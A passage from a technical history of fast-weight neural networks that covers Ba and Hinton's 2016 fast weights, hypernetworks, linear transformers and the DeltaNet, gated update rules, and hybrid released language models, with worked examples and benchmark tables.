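On a task where only one of two levers gave a reward, self-modification with selection found the right lever after about 40 rounds. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing and eventually kept the pole up for about 100 steps. This suggests that selection had also favoured networks that were better at modifying themselves. When the rewarded lever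 changed at random intervals, the selected networks adapted only if they received the reward as an input.

The tasks are very small, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their selection procedure is itself a simple meta-optimiser. It is an outer loop in the sense used here, because a person specified the reward and how strongly it affects which versions run. But unlike gradient descent on the initial weights, it leaves the changes themselves to the network.

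## Fast weights as attention to the recent past, 2016

In 2016, Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and three researchers at Google DeepMind returned to fast weights and kept the update rule fixed. They added a fast weight matrix to an ordinary recurrent network and used gradient descent to train only the slow weights. Attention had just greatly improved machine translation, and they presented fast weights as a form of attention that a brain could plausibly carry out.

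### Writing, then settling

At every time step, the network writes its hidden state h(t) into the fast weights A:

A(t) = λA(t−1) + η h(t) h(t)ᵀ

This is the decaying Hebbian rule used in the palimpsest memories of 1986. Ba and colleagues set λ to 0.95 and η to 0.5 unless they noted otherwise.

The next hidden state forms in two stages. The slow weights W and C first turn the old state and the new input x(t) into a preliminary state:

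h₀(t+1) = f(W h(t) + C x(t))

Here f sets negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An inner loop (unrelated to the one in meta-learning) then revises this state a set number of times:

hₛ₊₁(t+1) = f([W h(t) + C x(t)] + A(t) hₛ(t+1))

The term in square brackets stays constant throughout the loop, so the input and the old state contribute the same amount at each step while the fast weights feed the current state back into itself. In a Hopfield network, by contrast, the query only sets the starting activity. The state after the last step becomes h(t+1), which the network then writes into A.

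The network needs no mechanism for choosing when or where to write, because it writes everything into the same matrix. Ba and colleagues considered this an advantage over the Neural Turing Machine of 2014, which has a separate memory tape that they found hard to imagine in a brain. Training can still influence what the memory contains, because the gradient includes the effect of the slow weights on the hidden states, and therefore on what the network stores.

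### The matrix as a weighted sum

The link to attention follows from writing out A as a decayed sum, as for the palimpsest memories. If A starts at zero, then after t steps

A(t) = η Σ λ^(t−τ) h(τ) h(τ)ᵀ, summed over τ from 1 to t

Multiplying by the current state h turns each h(τ)ᵀ h into a dot product, which is a single number:

A(t) h = η Σ λ^(t−τ) (h(τ) · h) h(τ)

The fast weights return a sum of past hidden states, each weighted by its similarity to the current state and by how recent it is.

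In an invented example, a network has four units that stand for the letters c and k and the digits 9 and 8. It has read "c9" and then "k8", which produced the states h(1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) and h(2) = (0, 1, 0, 1). The letter c then appears again as the query, and the preliminary state is (1, 0.2, 0, 0), because the network represents c as slightly similar to k. With λ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, the older state gets the weight 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 and the newer one 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1. The weighted sum of the two states is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45, 0.1), so the unit for 9 receives 0.45 and the unit for 8 receives 0.1. Computing A(2) first and multiplying it by the preliminary state gives the same result.

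Ba and colleagues expected further passes through the loop to focus attention on the past states that attract the current one. In this example, a second pass without normalisation raises the two digits to 0.855 and 0.2. The ratio between them falls slightly because the newer state has decayed less, so any sharpening would have to come from the nonlinear function and the normalisation. Extra passes made little difference in their retrieval experiment.

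The identity means that a brain would not need to keep copies of its past activity, since the synapses would hold their combined effect. In their computer simulations, however, Ba and colleagues did keep the copies. With 50 units and ten past steps, the copies take up 500 numbers and the matrix 2,500, so storing the copies takes less memory as long as the sequence has fewer steps than the network has units. Storing them also made it practical to train on batches of 128 sequences, each of which would otherwise need its own matrix.

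### Layer normalisation

The recalled input can easily become far too large or too small. If all activities doubled, the dot products would quadruple and the past states they multiply would double, so A(t)h would grow eightfold while the input through W would only double.

Ba and colleagues therefore applied layer normalisation on every pass through the loop. Ba and Hinton had developed this method with Jamie Kiros the same year. It takes the total inputs to all the recurrent units at that moment, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each unit then applies its own trained gain and bias before the function f. This keeps the hidden states, and hence later dot products, within a similar range. Ba and colleagues found that it made the network less sensitive to the choice of λ and η. However, they published no comparison with an unnormalised version, as noted by a reviewer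 for NIPS (2016), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper.

### Recalling a digit

The first experiment used a task very well suited to this memory. The network read a string such as "c9k8j3f1??c", one character at a time, and had to give the digit that followed the first c, which is 9. It was trained on 100,000 such strings and tested on another 20,000. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

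| Network | 20 units | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 62.11 | 60.23 | 0.34 |
| LSTM | 60.81 | 1.85 | 0 |
| LSTM with an associative memory | 60.13 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Fast weights | 1.81 | 0 | 0 |

A network that remembered the four digits but not their letters, and always chose the most frequent digit, would be wrong 62% of the time. The small networks without fast weights were wrong about 60% of the time, so they had apparently learned which digits occurred but very little about which letter each belonged to. This failure is another instance of the binding problem.

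With 100 units, the LSTM made no errors either, and another NIPS reviewer worried that fast weights helped mainly in small networks. *Fast Weight Long Short-Term Memory* (Keller, Sridhar and Wang, 2018) largely settles this point for the retrieval task by using longer strings, with 15 pairs instead of four. The fast weight network answered every question correctly with 50 or 100 units, while an LSTM with layer normalisation and 100 units was right only 18.4% of the time.

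Keller and colleagues also made the task harder by presenting all the letters first and then all the digits in the same order, as in "abcd1234??b". With four pairs, the fast weight network still reached 91.9% accuracy with 100 units, but with eight pairs it fell to 30.5%. Choosing the most frequent of eight random digits would be right 30% of the time, so the network had learned practically nothing about the pairing.

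This failure comes from the update rule, which can only link a letter to a digit if both are present in the same hidden state. In the original task, the slow weights have to carry each letter forward one step, until its digit arrives. In the rearranged task with eight pairs, they have to carry it eight steps, together with the seven other letters. Keller and colleagues therefore put the same fast weights into an LSTM, whose gates are better at holding information over several steps. The combination reached 93.3% with 50 units, while the LSTM on its own reached 25.7%.

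### Glimpses, faces and a game

Two further experiments tested whether fast weights can hold intermediate results. The network saw an image as a series of 24 small patches, some showing a large region coarsely and others showing parts of that region in detail. It could store its result for the whole region in the fast weights, use its units to process the parts, and combine the results. This resembles Hinton's program of 1973, which set one letter aside to draw another.

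Ba and colleagues simplified the task considerably by fixing the order of the patches in advance and giving the network a signal for when to store a result. The images were handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and photographs of faces with one of six expressions, such as disgust or surprise. The training photographs showed 317 people, and the test photographs showed 20 others. The table again gives errors in percent and includes a convolutional network, the standard design for images, which processes all the patches at once.

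| Network | Digits, 50 units | Digits, 100 units | Digits, 200 units | Faces, 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 12.95 | 1.95 | 1.42 | 18.89 |
| LSTM | 12.00 | 1.55 | 1.10 | 18.68 |
| Fast weights | 7.21 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 13.66 |
| Convolutional network | 1.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 11.77 |

Fast weights beat the other two recurrent networks in every column. The convolutional network was far better than fast weights on digits at 50 units and clearly better on faces. At 200 units it did worse on digits, by about five of MNIST's 10,000 test images. Ba and colleagues attributed its lead on faces to efficient weight sharing and access to all the information at once. They added that a fixed order of glimpses removes the main advantage a sequential network could have, which is the ability to skip irrelevant parts of an image.

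In the last experiment, an agent learned from rewards to play Catch. A ball falls by one pixel per frame, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row to meet it. The screen goes blank after the first few frames, so the agent has to remember where the ball and the paddle were. On a screen 24 pixels high with five visible frames, the remaining 19 are blank. All the agents had 128 recurrent units, and the one with fast weights learned faster than those with a plain recurrent network or an LSTM. Its advantage was larger on the 24-pixel screen than on a 16-pixel one. Ba and colleagues showed only learning curves, averaged over the five best settings from a random search, so the results are better evidence of what each design can achieve than of how reliably it does so.

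None of these tasks requires true recursion. The image experiments stored results at only one level, whereas a sentence can contain a clause that contains another clause. One NIPS reviewer asked for a task that requires recursion, preferably in language. The reviewer also objected to the submitted paper's claim that its main contribution was to neuroscience and cognitive science. The published version claims a contribution to machine learning, with implications for those two fields.

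### A rule that nobody trains

Ba and colleagues' network is not a fast weight programmer in the 1991 sense. No slow net outputs a key, a value or a decision about whether to write. The update rule and its decay are fixed, and the same hidden state serves as both key and value. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* distinguishes pre-wired rules for associating given patterns from learned keys and values. That distinction applies only in part here, because gradient descent shapes the patterns. But a single vector must resemble later queries, contain the answer to them, and serve as the network's working state.

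The fixed decay rate, λ, has to suit the task. In the first experiment λ was 0.9, so the earliest of the four pairs had 43% of its strength left when the question came. With 15 pairs, it would have had 4% left. Keller and colleagues compared 0.9 and 0.99 and chose 0.99, which leaves 74% over 15 pairs. The network also stores irrelevant states as strongly as important ones, and a NIPS reviewer expected it to do worse on tasks that require remembering only certain inputs. None of the experiments tested this directly.

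### Hypernetworks

In *HyperNetworks*, Ha, Dai and Le (2016) trained one network to generate the weights of another, and credited Schmidhuber's papers of 1992 and 1993 with the concept. Their static version learns a short description of each layer in an image network and computes the layer's weights from it. This reduced one network's trained parameters from 2.2 million to 0.15 million, but raised its error on a standard set of small photographs from 5.66% to 7.23%. The generated weights are the same for every image, so they are not fast weights.

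The dynamic version is closer to a fast weight programmer. A small recurrent network reads the input and the main network's state, and adjusts the main network's weights at every step. Generating whole matrices took too much memory, so Ha and colleagues let it multiply each row of a fixed matrix by a factor:

h(t) = f(d_h ⊙ W_h h(t−1) + d_x ⊙ W_x x(t) + b)

where d_h and d_x are the lists of factors, b is a bias that also changes, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In a language model with 1,000 units, the thousand factors for each matrix depended on only four numbers. They also don't accumulate, because the small network computes them afresh at each step. The weights therefore change quickly but store no associations, and the memory remains in the activity of the two networks.

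The method still improved predictions when applied to an LSTM. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, the model needed 1.265 bits per character, compared with 1.312 for an LSTM of the same width and 1.306 for a wider one with more parameters. Layer normalisation alone did almost as well, at 1.267, and the two together reached 1.250. On handwriting, however, the hypernetwork did clearly better without layer normalisation. In text, the weights changed most between words and little within words such as "reservation".

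The term "hypernetwork" now covers much more than sequence models. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) defines it as a function that turns any conditioning input into the weights of a primary network. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), that input can be a task description, the structure of the target network, the identity of a class, or noise. Most of these inputs stay the same throughout a sequence.

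### Schlag and Schmidhuber's gated fast weights

In 2017 Imanol Schlag and Jürgen Schmidhuber returned to using a separate slow net in their workshop paper *Gated Fast Weights for On-The-Fly Neural Program Generation*. Keller and colleagues describe a design in which a separate network produces the fast weights of a main recurrent network, and gradient descent trains the whole system. Schmidhuber's *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020) presents the 2017 paper as later work on his 1993 outer product updates.

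In *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) extended their earlier work with a memory that needs two keys to return a value. After "Mary went to the kitchen", trained networks produce one vector for Mary, one for the relation "is at" and one for the kitchen, and the memory stores the product of all three. If Mary then goes to the office, the delta rule replaces the kitchen with the office under the same two keys. A decaying sum with λ = 0.9 would return the office vector plus 0.9 times the kitchen vector.

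Schlag and Schmidhuber tested this on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of questions about short artificial stories. A single model trained on all 20 had an average error rate of 1.34% over ten runs, versus 6.4% for the best earlier system in their comparison.

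## Linear transformers and the DeltaNet, 2020 to 2026

By 2020 transformers had displaced recurrent networks in translation and language modelling, and several groups were trying to make attention more efficient. That year, in *Transformers are RNNs*, Angelos Katharopoulos and three colleagues replaced the softmax with a simpler function, which allowed a matrix of fixed size to replace attention's growing list of keys and values. In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that this matrix is the fast weight matrix of a fast weight programmer, and gave it a better update rule. Descendants of their layer now make up about three quarters of the layers in some of the largest open-weight language models.

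### Attention with the softmax

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention layer multiplies the input vector x_t by three slow matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q_t = W_Q x_t,  k_t = W_K x_t,  v_t = W_V x_t

It adds the key and the value as new columns to two matrices, K_t and V_t, which therefore have t columns after t tokens. The output is

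y_t = V_t softmax(K_tᵀ q_t)

The product K_tᵀ q_t lists the dot products of the query with the stored keys. If sᵢ is the i-th of these, the i-th value gets the share exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ) in the output. (In practice the layer first divides the dot products by the square root of the key's length in entries.)

In the earlier example, the value 2 is stored under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The query (1, 0) gives scores of 1 and 0.6, which the softmax turns into shares of 0.60 and 0.40, so the output is 3.2. If the slow weights make the query ten times as long, the scores are 10 and 6, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is 2.05. Training can therefore make the lookup as sharp as a task requires.

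Each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. The thousandth token requires a thousand comparisons, and a text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion in total. The layer also has to store every key and value in a KV cache.

### Removing the softmax

Without the softmax, the output is V_t (K_tᵀ q_t). In a product of matrices, the brackets can move without changing the result:

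V_t (K_tᵀ q_t) = (V_t K_tᵀ) q_t

On the left, the layer compares the query with every key and then adds up the values. On the right, it combines the keys and values first, before any query arrives. Written out column by column, that combination is a sum of outer products:

V_t K_tᵀ = v₁ k₁ᵀ + v₂ k₂ᵀ + … + v_t k_tᵀ

Call this sum W_t. Only its last term is new at step t, so the whole layer reduces to

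W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = W_t q_t

This is the outer product memory of 1972, which returned 5 instead of 2 in the small example.

The matrix takes much less storage than the list for long texts. With keys and values of 128 entries, the matrix has 16,384 numbers, while the list grows by 256 numbers per token and becomes larger than the matrix after 64 tokens. After a million tokens, the list has 256 million numbers and the matrix still has 16,384. Irie and Gershman point out that keeping the whole list has no benefit in a layer without the softmax, since a matrix of fixed size would produce the same outputs.

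Katharopoulos and colleagues did not simply drop the softmax. They replaced exp(k · q) with φ(k) · φ(q), where φ adds 1 to each positive entry of a vector and takes the exponential of each negative one, which keeps every score positive. They also kept the division by the sum of the scores. For this the layer needs only one more running total, z_t = z_{t−1} + φ(k_t), and the output becomes

y_t = W_t φ(q_t) / (z_t · φ(q_t))

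where W_t now adds up v φ(k)ᵀ. The division makes the output a proper average, but it doesn't restore the sharpness of the softmax. If one leaves φ out in the small example, the output is 5 / 1.6, or about 3.1, and a query ten times as long returns the same number because the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold. According to Irie and Gershman, later models showed that the division is unnecessary in practice.

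### What matches the design of 1991

Linear attention without the division is exactly equivalent to a fast weight programmer that uses the per-unit interface and adds its changes without squashing them. The slow net consists of W_K and W_V, the key is the FROM vector, the value is the TO vector, and W_t is the fast net. With the same slow weights, the two systems produce the same output for every input sequence.

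Schmidhuber's system of 1991 and 1992 used the same principle as a linear transformer, but differences in detail mean the two would not give identical outputs. Schmidhuber's system squashed the fast weights after each addition, gave the fast net the external input instead of a learned query, and computed each step's output before that step's write.

The equivalence does not cover softmax attention, because no φ with a finite number of outputs reproduces exp(k · q) for all keys and queries. An ordinary transformer would therefore need a fast weight matrix with infinitely many columns. The Performer, a linear transformer by Krzysztof Choromanski and colleagues, approximates exp(k · q) with randomly chosen features, and the approximation becomes exact only with infinitely many of them.

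Modern linear transformers also have depth and parallel training, which the 1991 experiments lacked. They stack many attention layers, usually with several independent memories (heads) in each, and put ordinary feedforward layers between them, so the keys that an upper layer writes can depend on what lower layers have retrieved. Schmidhuber's system had to process a sequence one step at a time, whereas the form V_t (K_tᵀ q_t) lets a computer process every position of a training text at once.

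### More keys than dimensions

The equivalence also means that linear attention shares the capacity problem of the old memories. The matrix can be overloaded when a text has more tokens than a key has entries. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber tested this with keys of 64 entries and sequences of 20 to 600 key-value pairs, each sequence followed by a query for one of its pairs. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Softmax attention did far better with keys of the same size, although it was hard to train to full convergence beyond 500 pairs.

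A φ with more outputs raises the limit. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proposed a φ that multiplies the positive or negative parts of pairs of entries. For two-dimensional keys it has four outputs, one for each quadrant of the plane. The keys (1, 2) and (−1, 2), whose dot product is 3, become (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), which are orthogonal. But (2, 1) also becomes (2, 0, 0, 0), so this φ can't separate keys in the same quadrant. In the retrieval test, three versions of the function expanded the 64 entries to 128, 256 and 384, and errors began near each of those numbers. The added capacity comes from a larger matrix, which a long enough text will still overload.

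### The delta rule

Their other repair changes what the network writes. Under the Hebbian rule, writing a new value to a key adds it to the old value instead of replacing it. If the key (1, 0) holds 2 and the network then writes 7, the matrix returns 9. Even if the network writes the same 2 again, the matrix returns 4.

The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960 for training simple networks, reads before it writes:

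W ← W + β (v − W k) kᵀ

Here W k is the value the key currently returns, and the network writes only the difference between that and the new value. In the example the difference is 7 − 2 = 5, and adding it makes the key return 7. The slow net computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current input. With β = 0 the memory ignores the new value, with β = 0.5 the key returns 4.5, halfway between old and new, and with β = 1 the new value replaces the old one. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber called the model the Delta Network, now usually known as the DeltaNet.

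Overlapping keys still interfere. After the first write in the small example, W is (2, 0), and the key (0.6, 0.8) returns 1.2. To make it return 5 with β = 1, the rule writes the missing 3.8 under that key, which adds (2.28, 3.04). W becomes (4.28, 3.04), and the second key returns 5. The first key returns 4.28 instead of the stored 2. This is closer than the 5 it returned under the Hebbian rule, but only the most recent write is certain to be correct.

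In Hinton and Plaut's terms, each write moves the weights directly to the line where the newest pair is correct, and usually off the lines for older pairs. If the two pairs kept alternating, the weights would approach (2, 4.75), where both are correct, and each round would reduce the error on the first key to 36% of its previous size. This convergence depends on repetition, but a text may mention a fact only once.

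Long keys can also make the error grow with each write. Suppose the network writes the value 1 to an empty memory under the key (2, 0), with β = 1. W becomes (2, 0), and the key returns 4 instead of 1. After a second write of the same pair, the key returns −8, and each further write triples the size of the error. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber scaled their keys so that the entries add up to 1, and found that their language models diverged without this. Newer versions scale keys to length 1, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) also describes as required for stability.

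In a second retrieval test, each sequence had 40 pairs drawn from only 20 keys and 20 values, so keys came up repeatedly with new values. The right answer to a query was the key's latest value. The additive rule failed this test, while the delta rule solved it and also did better than two versions of an earlier update rule from the same group.

### Translation and language modelling

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber compared different functions φ, but not update rules, on English-to-German translation. They measured BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation, with higher scores being better. The standard transformer scored 27.7 and the linear transformer of 2020 scored 26.8. Their own φ scored 26.9 with 256 outputs and 27.1 with 512. The Performer needed 512 outputs to match the standard transformer and scored only 24.4 with 64. Because sentences are short, translation doesn't require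 much capacity from a fixed-size memory.

They tested the delta rule on WikiText-103, a 103-million-word collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexity, which expresses the model's uncertainty about the next word as, roughly, a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

| Model | Update rule | 40 million parameters | 90 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with softmax | none | 34.1 | 29.6 |
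| Linear transformer | additive | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| DeltaNet | delta | 35.5 | 31.5 |
| Performer | additive | 39.6 | 33.8 |
| Performer with the delta rule | delta | 37.2 | 31.8 |

These settings were chosen to overload the memory. In the smaller model, each key has 16 entries and the context has 256 words. The delta rule closed two thirds of the gap between the linear and standard transformers in that model, and a little under half in the larger one.

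The difference was much greater when the models carried their fast weights over from one stretch of text to the next without ever clearing them. The perplexity of the additive rule rose above 260, while the DeltaNet reached 29.4 with a memory of 130,000 numbers, slightly better than its best result with a limited context (31.1). Transformer-XL, which keeps a cache of earlier activity, had a perplexity of 65.5 with a cache of the same size and 30.1 with about a million numbers. It did better than the DeltaNet with two million, reaching 27.4. The delta rule slowed training only slightly, from 66,000 words per second to 63,000.

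### Decay and gating

The delta rule removes an old association only when the same key, or a similar one, comes up again. If a text moves on to a new subject, the associations from the old subject stay in the matrix and interfere with new ones. Decay can clear them without the keys.

RetNet, from 2023, multiplies the fast weight matrix by a fixed decay factor λ at every step. This is the decaying Hebbian rule of the palimpsest memories of 1986, except that keys and values are now separate. Mamba-2, from 2024, computes λ for each token, so it can keep its memory throughout a passage and clear it at the end. It came out of research on state space models, which are recurrent networks without the nonlinear function. Irie and Gershman remark that the names of such models obscure how closely they are related. In their notation, most recent designs differ only in the update rule.

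| Model | New fast weights | What the input controls |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | W + v kᵀ | key and value |
| RetNet | λW + v kᵀ | key and value (λ is fixed) |
| Mamba-2 | λW + v kᵀ | also λ |
| DeltaNet | W + β (v − W k) kᵀ | also β |
| Gated DeltaNet | λW + β (v − λW k) kᵀ | also λ and β |
| Kimi Delta Attention | W D + β (v − W D k) kᵀ | also β and a separate decay for each key dimension, D |
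| RWKV-7 | W D − (W c)(a ⊙ c)ᵀ + v kᵀ | also D, a separate key for erasing, c, and an erasing strength for each key dimension, a |

D is a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each column of W by its own number. Suppose W is (2, 5), so that the key (1, 0) holds 2 and the key (0, 1) holds 5, and the first key gets the new value 7. With λ = 0.9 and β = 1, the Gated DeltaNet first shrinks W to (1.8, 4.5) and then adds the missing 5.2 to the first column. This gives (7, 4.5), so the second value has shrunk even though nothing replaced it. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) can multiply the first column by 0.9 and the second by 1 before the same write, which gives (7, 5). *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that KDA reduces to the Gated DeltaNet when all the diagonal entries of D are equal.

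KDA still uses a single β to set both how much to erase and how much to write. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), at NVIDIA, separate the two, with one number per key dimension for erasing and one per value dimension for writing. They also ran the clearest test of the delta rule itself. They trained two models with the same gates and 1.3 billion parameters each, one using their full rule and the other adding values without first reading what was already stored.

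The two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well, with perplexities of 15.9 and 16.3. They differed more on needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model has to find a piece of information planted in a long text. On one test with 4,000 tokens, accuracy was 93.0% with the correction and 85.4% without it. On another with 2,000 tokens, in which the planted values were harder to store, accuracy was 89.8% with the correction and 72.1% without it. So the correction mainly improves recall, and its benefit hardly shows in perplexity.

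Decay does not always help. Irie and Gershman report that in unpublished experiments it worsened results in certain game environments. They recommend trying the DeltaNet with and without decay, and advise against choosing a model for other tasks based on language results alone.

### Training in chunks

A matrix that depends on its own previous state is slow to train on graphics processors, which are fast only when they can do many multiplications at once. A text of 4,096 tokens would require 4,096 small steps, one after another. The attention form avoids these steps, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length.

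Chunked processing combines the two. It cuts the text into chunks of, say, 64 tokens and collects the queries, keys and values of a chunk as the columns of Q, K and V. If W is the matrix at the start of the chunk, the additive rule gives

Y = W Q + V (KᵀQ ⊙ M)

W ← W + V Kᵀ

The first term of Y gives the contribution of all earlier chunks. The second is attention within the chunk, without the softmax, where the ones and zeros in M keep each token from reading later ones. This reduces the 4,096 sequential steps to 64, each made of large matrix products. The backward pass also needs less storage, because the computer can keep the fast weight matrix only at the chunk boundaries and recompute it in between.

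The delta rule seems to rule this out, because each correction depends on what the memory returns, and so on all the corrections before it. Songlin Yang and colleagues published a parallel algorithm for it in 2024. In outline, let uᵢ = βᵢ (vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁ kᵢ) be the correction that the rule writes at token i. The memory at that point is the matrix from the start of the chunk plus the corrections written since, so

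uᵢ = βᵢ (vᵢ − W kᵢ − Σ uⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ)), summed over all earlier j in the chunk

This formula replaces the intermediate matrices with dot products between keys, which a graphics processor can compute all at once. Substitution then gives the corrections one by one, starting with the first. The rest of the chunk's computation is the same as under the additive rule, with the corrections in place of the values.

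In the small example with β = 1, the first correction is 2 and the second is 5 − 2 × 0.6 = 3.8, the same as before. The result is exact, unlike Hope's chunked updates.

Decay requires only some extra factors in these formulas. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained their hybrid of Gated DeltaNet-2 and short-range attention at 38,000 tokens per second on a single processor, and the speed fell only to 36,100 as the texts grew longer. A Transformer slowed sharply over the same range.

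### Which computations the rules allow

The update rule also determines what a layer can compute. RetNet and Mamba-2 multiply the old memory by a number between 0 and 1, so they can keep or shrink it but not reverse its sign. According to Irie and Gershman, Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues found in 2025 that such models fail at parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The DeltaNet can solve it if β is allowed to reach 2 instead of 1.

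A memory with a single number shows why. The memory W starts at 1, and the key is 1. For each 1 in the string, the network writes the value 0 with β = 2, which changes W to W + 2 (0 − W) = −W. For each 0, it sets β to 0, which leaves W unchanged. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, W becomes −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final negative sign means the number of ones was odd. If β were at most 1, the sign could never flip. The DeltaNet of 2021 had this restriction, which may also explain why a DeltaNet did so badly on parity in the tests of Hope.

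More complicated tasks of this type need more complicated changes to the memory. DeltaProduct, by Julien Siems and colleagues (2025), applies the delta rule several times per token, which further widens the range of tasks it can solve. Transformers with a softmax fail or struggle on some of these tasks, even some that a simple machine with a few states can solve. But they are excellent at certain counting tasks, such as recognising a string of a's followed by the same number of b's.

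It's unclear how much this matters for ordinary language. Hatamizadeh and colleagues raised the upper limit of their erasing gate from 1 to 2 and found no consistent gain in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The average score on language and common-sense questions was 53.0% with the higher limit and 53.1% with the original one.

### Recall compared with attention

Exact recall remains the main weakness. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained all their models of this size on the same 100 billion tokens, in texts of 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first results column averages six sets of realistic retrieval questions. The next two show needle tests in which several planted items compete, and the last shows a test with a single item in a text twice as long as the training texts.

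| Model | Realistic retrieval | Several items, 1,000 tokens | Several items, 2,000 tokens | One item, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 38.1 | 75.6 | 66.6 | 0.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 21.2 | 55.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 28.1 | 58.0 | 37.0 | 97.6 |
| KDA | 28.7 | 54.0 | 44.2 | 70.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 29.9 | 72.6 | 51.4 | 97.8 |
| KDA with short-range attention | 40.1 | 91.4 | 84.0 | 26.2 |
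| Gated DeltaNet-2 with short-range attention | 42.3 | 93.0 | 84.6 | 27.4 |

On realistic questions, the Transformer beat every model that relied on fast weights alone, by 8 to 11 points. On one of the six sets, it answered 54.8% correctly, while the best of those models answered 20.0%. Better update rules have narrowed the gap on competing items, as expected from rules designed to reduce interference, but have barely narrowed it on realistic questions.

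The Transformer was a weak baseline, so its zero in the last column is not decisive evidence for fast weights. It found the single item in only 51.2% of texts of 4,000 tokens, the length it had trained on.

The last two models in the table also use attention over the most recent 2,000 tokens. This made them better than the Transformer at retrieval within that range. At 8,000 tokens they did much worse than the same models without attention, presumably because they had learned to rely on the attention layers for recall, and those layers could no longer reach the planted item.

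Comparisons of prediction quality also depend on model size. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compares Gated DeltaNet layers with softmax attention in small models of four widths. At a width of 128, Gated DeltaNet's perplexity was lower by 2.79. Its advantage shrank to 2.55 at 256 and 1.12 at 512, and at 1,024 softmax attention was ahead by 0.10. Results from small models alone are therefore poor evidence that fast weights could replace attention altogether.

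### Hybrids in released models

The large released models keep some attention layers and mix them with fast-weight layers. The ratio of the two is nearly the same across these models.

| Released | Model | Parameters | Update rule | Fast weight layers to attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| October 2025 | Kimi Linear | 48 billion | KDA | 3 to 1 |
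| 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 48 to 16 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | KDA | 69 to 24 |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 36 to 12 |
| November 2026 | AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 80 billion | KDA | 3 to 1 |

Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Kimi is one from Moonshot AI. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the Qwen models from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 use the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. That would include the 2.4-trillion-parameter model that Alibaba released on 12 August 2026.

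Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026), and Kimi's model card lists 93 layers. In the launch announcement, Kimi (2026) ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models it tested. A design that is three quarters fast weights can therefore come close to the best models of its time.

The fast weights are a small part of such a model. According to its model card, Qwen3.5-27B has 48 value heads per Gated DeltaNet layer, with a head dimension of 128. If each head has a 128 by 128 matrix, the 48 Gated DeltaNet layers together have about 38 million fast weights, compared with 27 billion slow ones. The fast weights belong to one text or conversation, and a new one starts with an empty memory.

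Qwen3.5 also mixes each token with the previous three before forming keys and values. When a digit arrives one token after a letter, the letter can still be part of the key. This eases the problem of linking a letter to a later digit, which Keller and colleagues found in 2018.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, used the same recipe to train their hybrid and a model with attention in every layer. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated, including tasks with long inputs. They described it as the first such design to beat full attention in a fair comparison. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing the Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points.

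Hatamizadeh and colleagues varied only the fast weight layers in a 31.6-billion-parameter hybrid that also had some full-attention layers. The average score on knowledge, code, mathematics and common-sense tests was 60.1% with Mamba-2, 61.3% with KDA and 62.7% with Gated DeltaNet-2. The update rule therefore still matters when a few attention layers can access the entire text.

The gains in speed appear mainly with long texts. In the small models of *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention*, the Gated DeltaNet became faster than softmax attention from 2,048 tokens. Kimi Linear needs up to 75% less KV cache, as expected when three in four of its layers don't keep one, and generates text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* reports a speed-up of more than ten times beyond 32,000 tokens, but fast weights are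 not the only cause, because Qwen3-Next also activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token.

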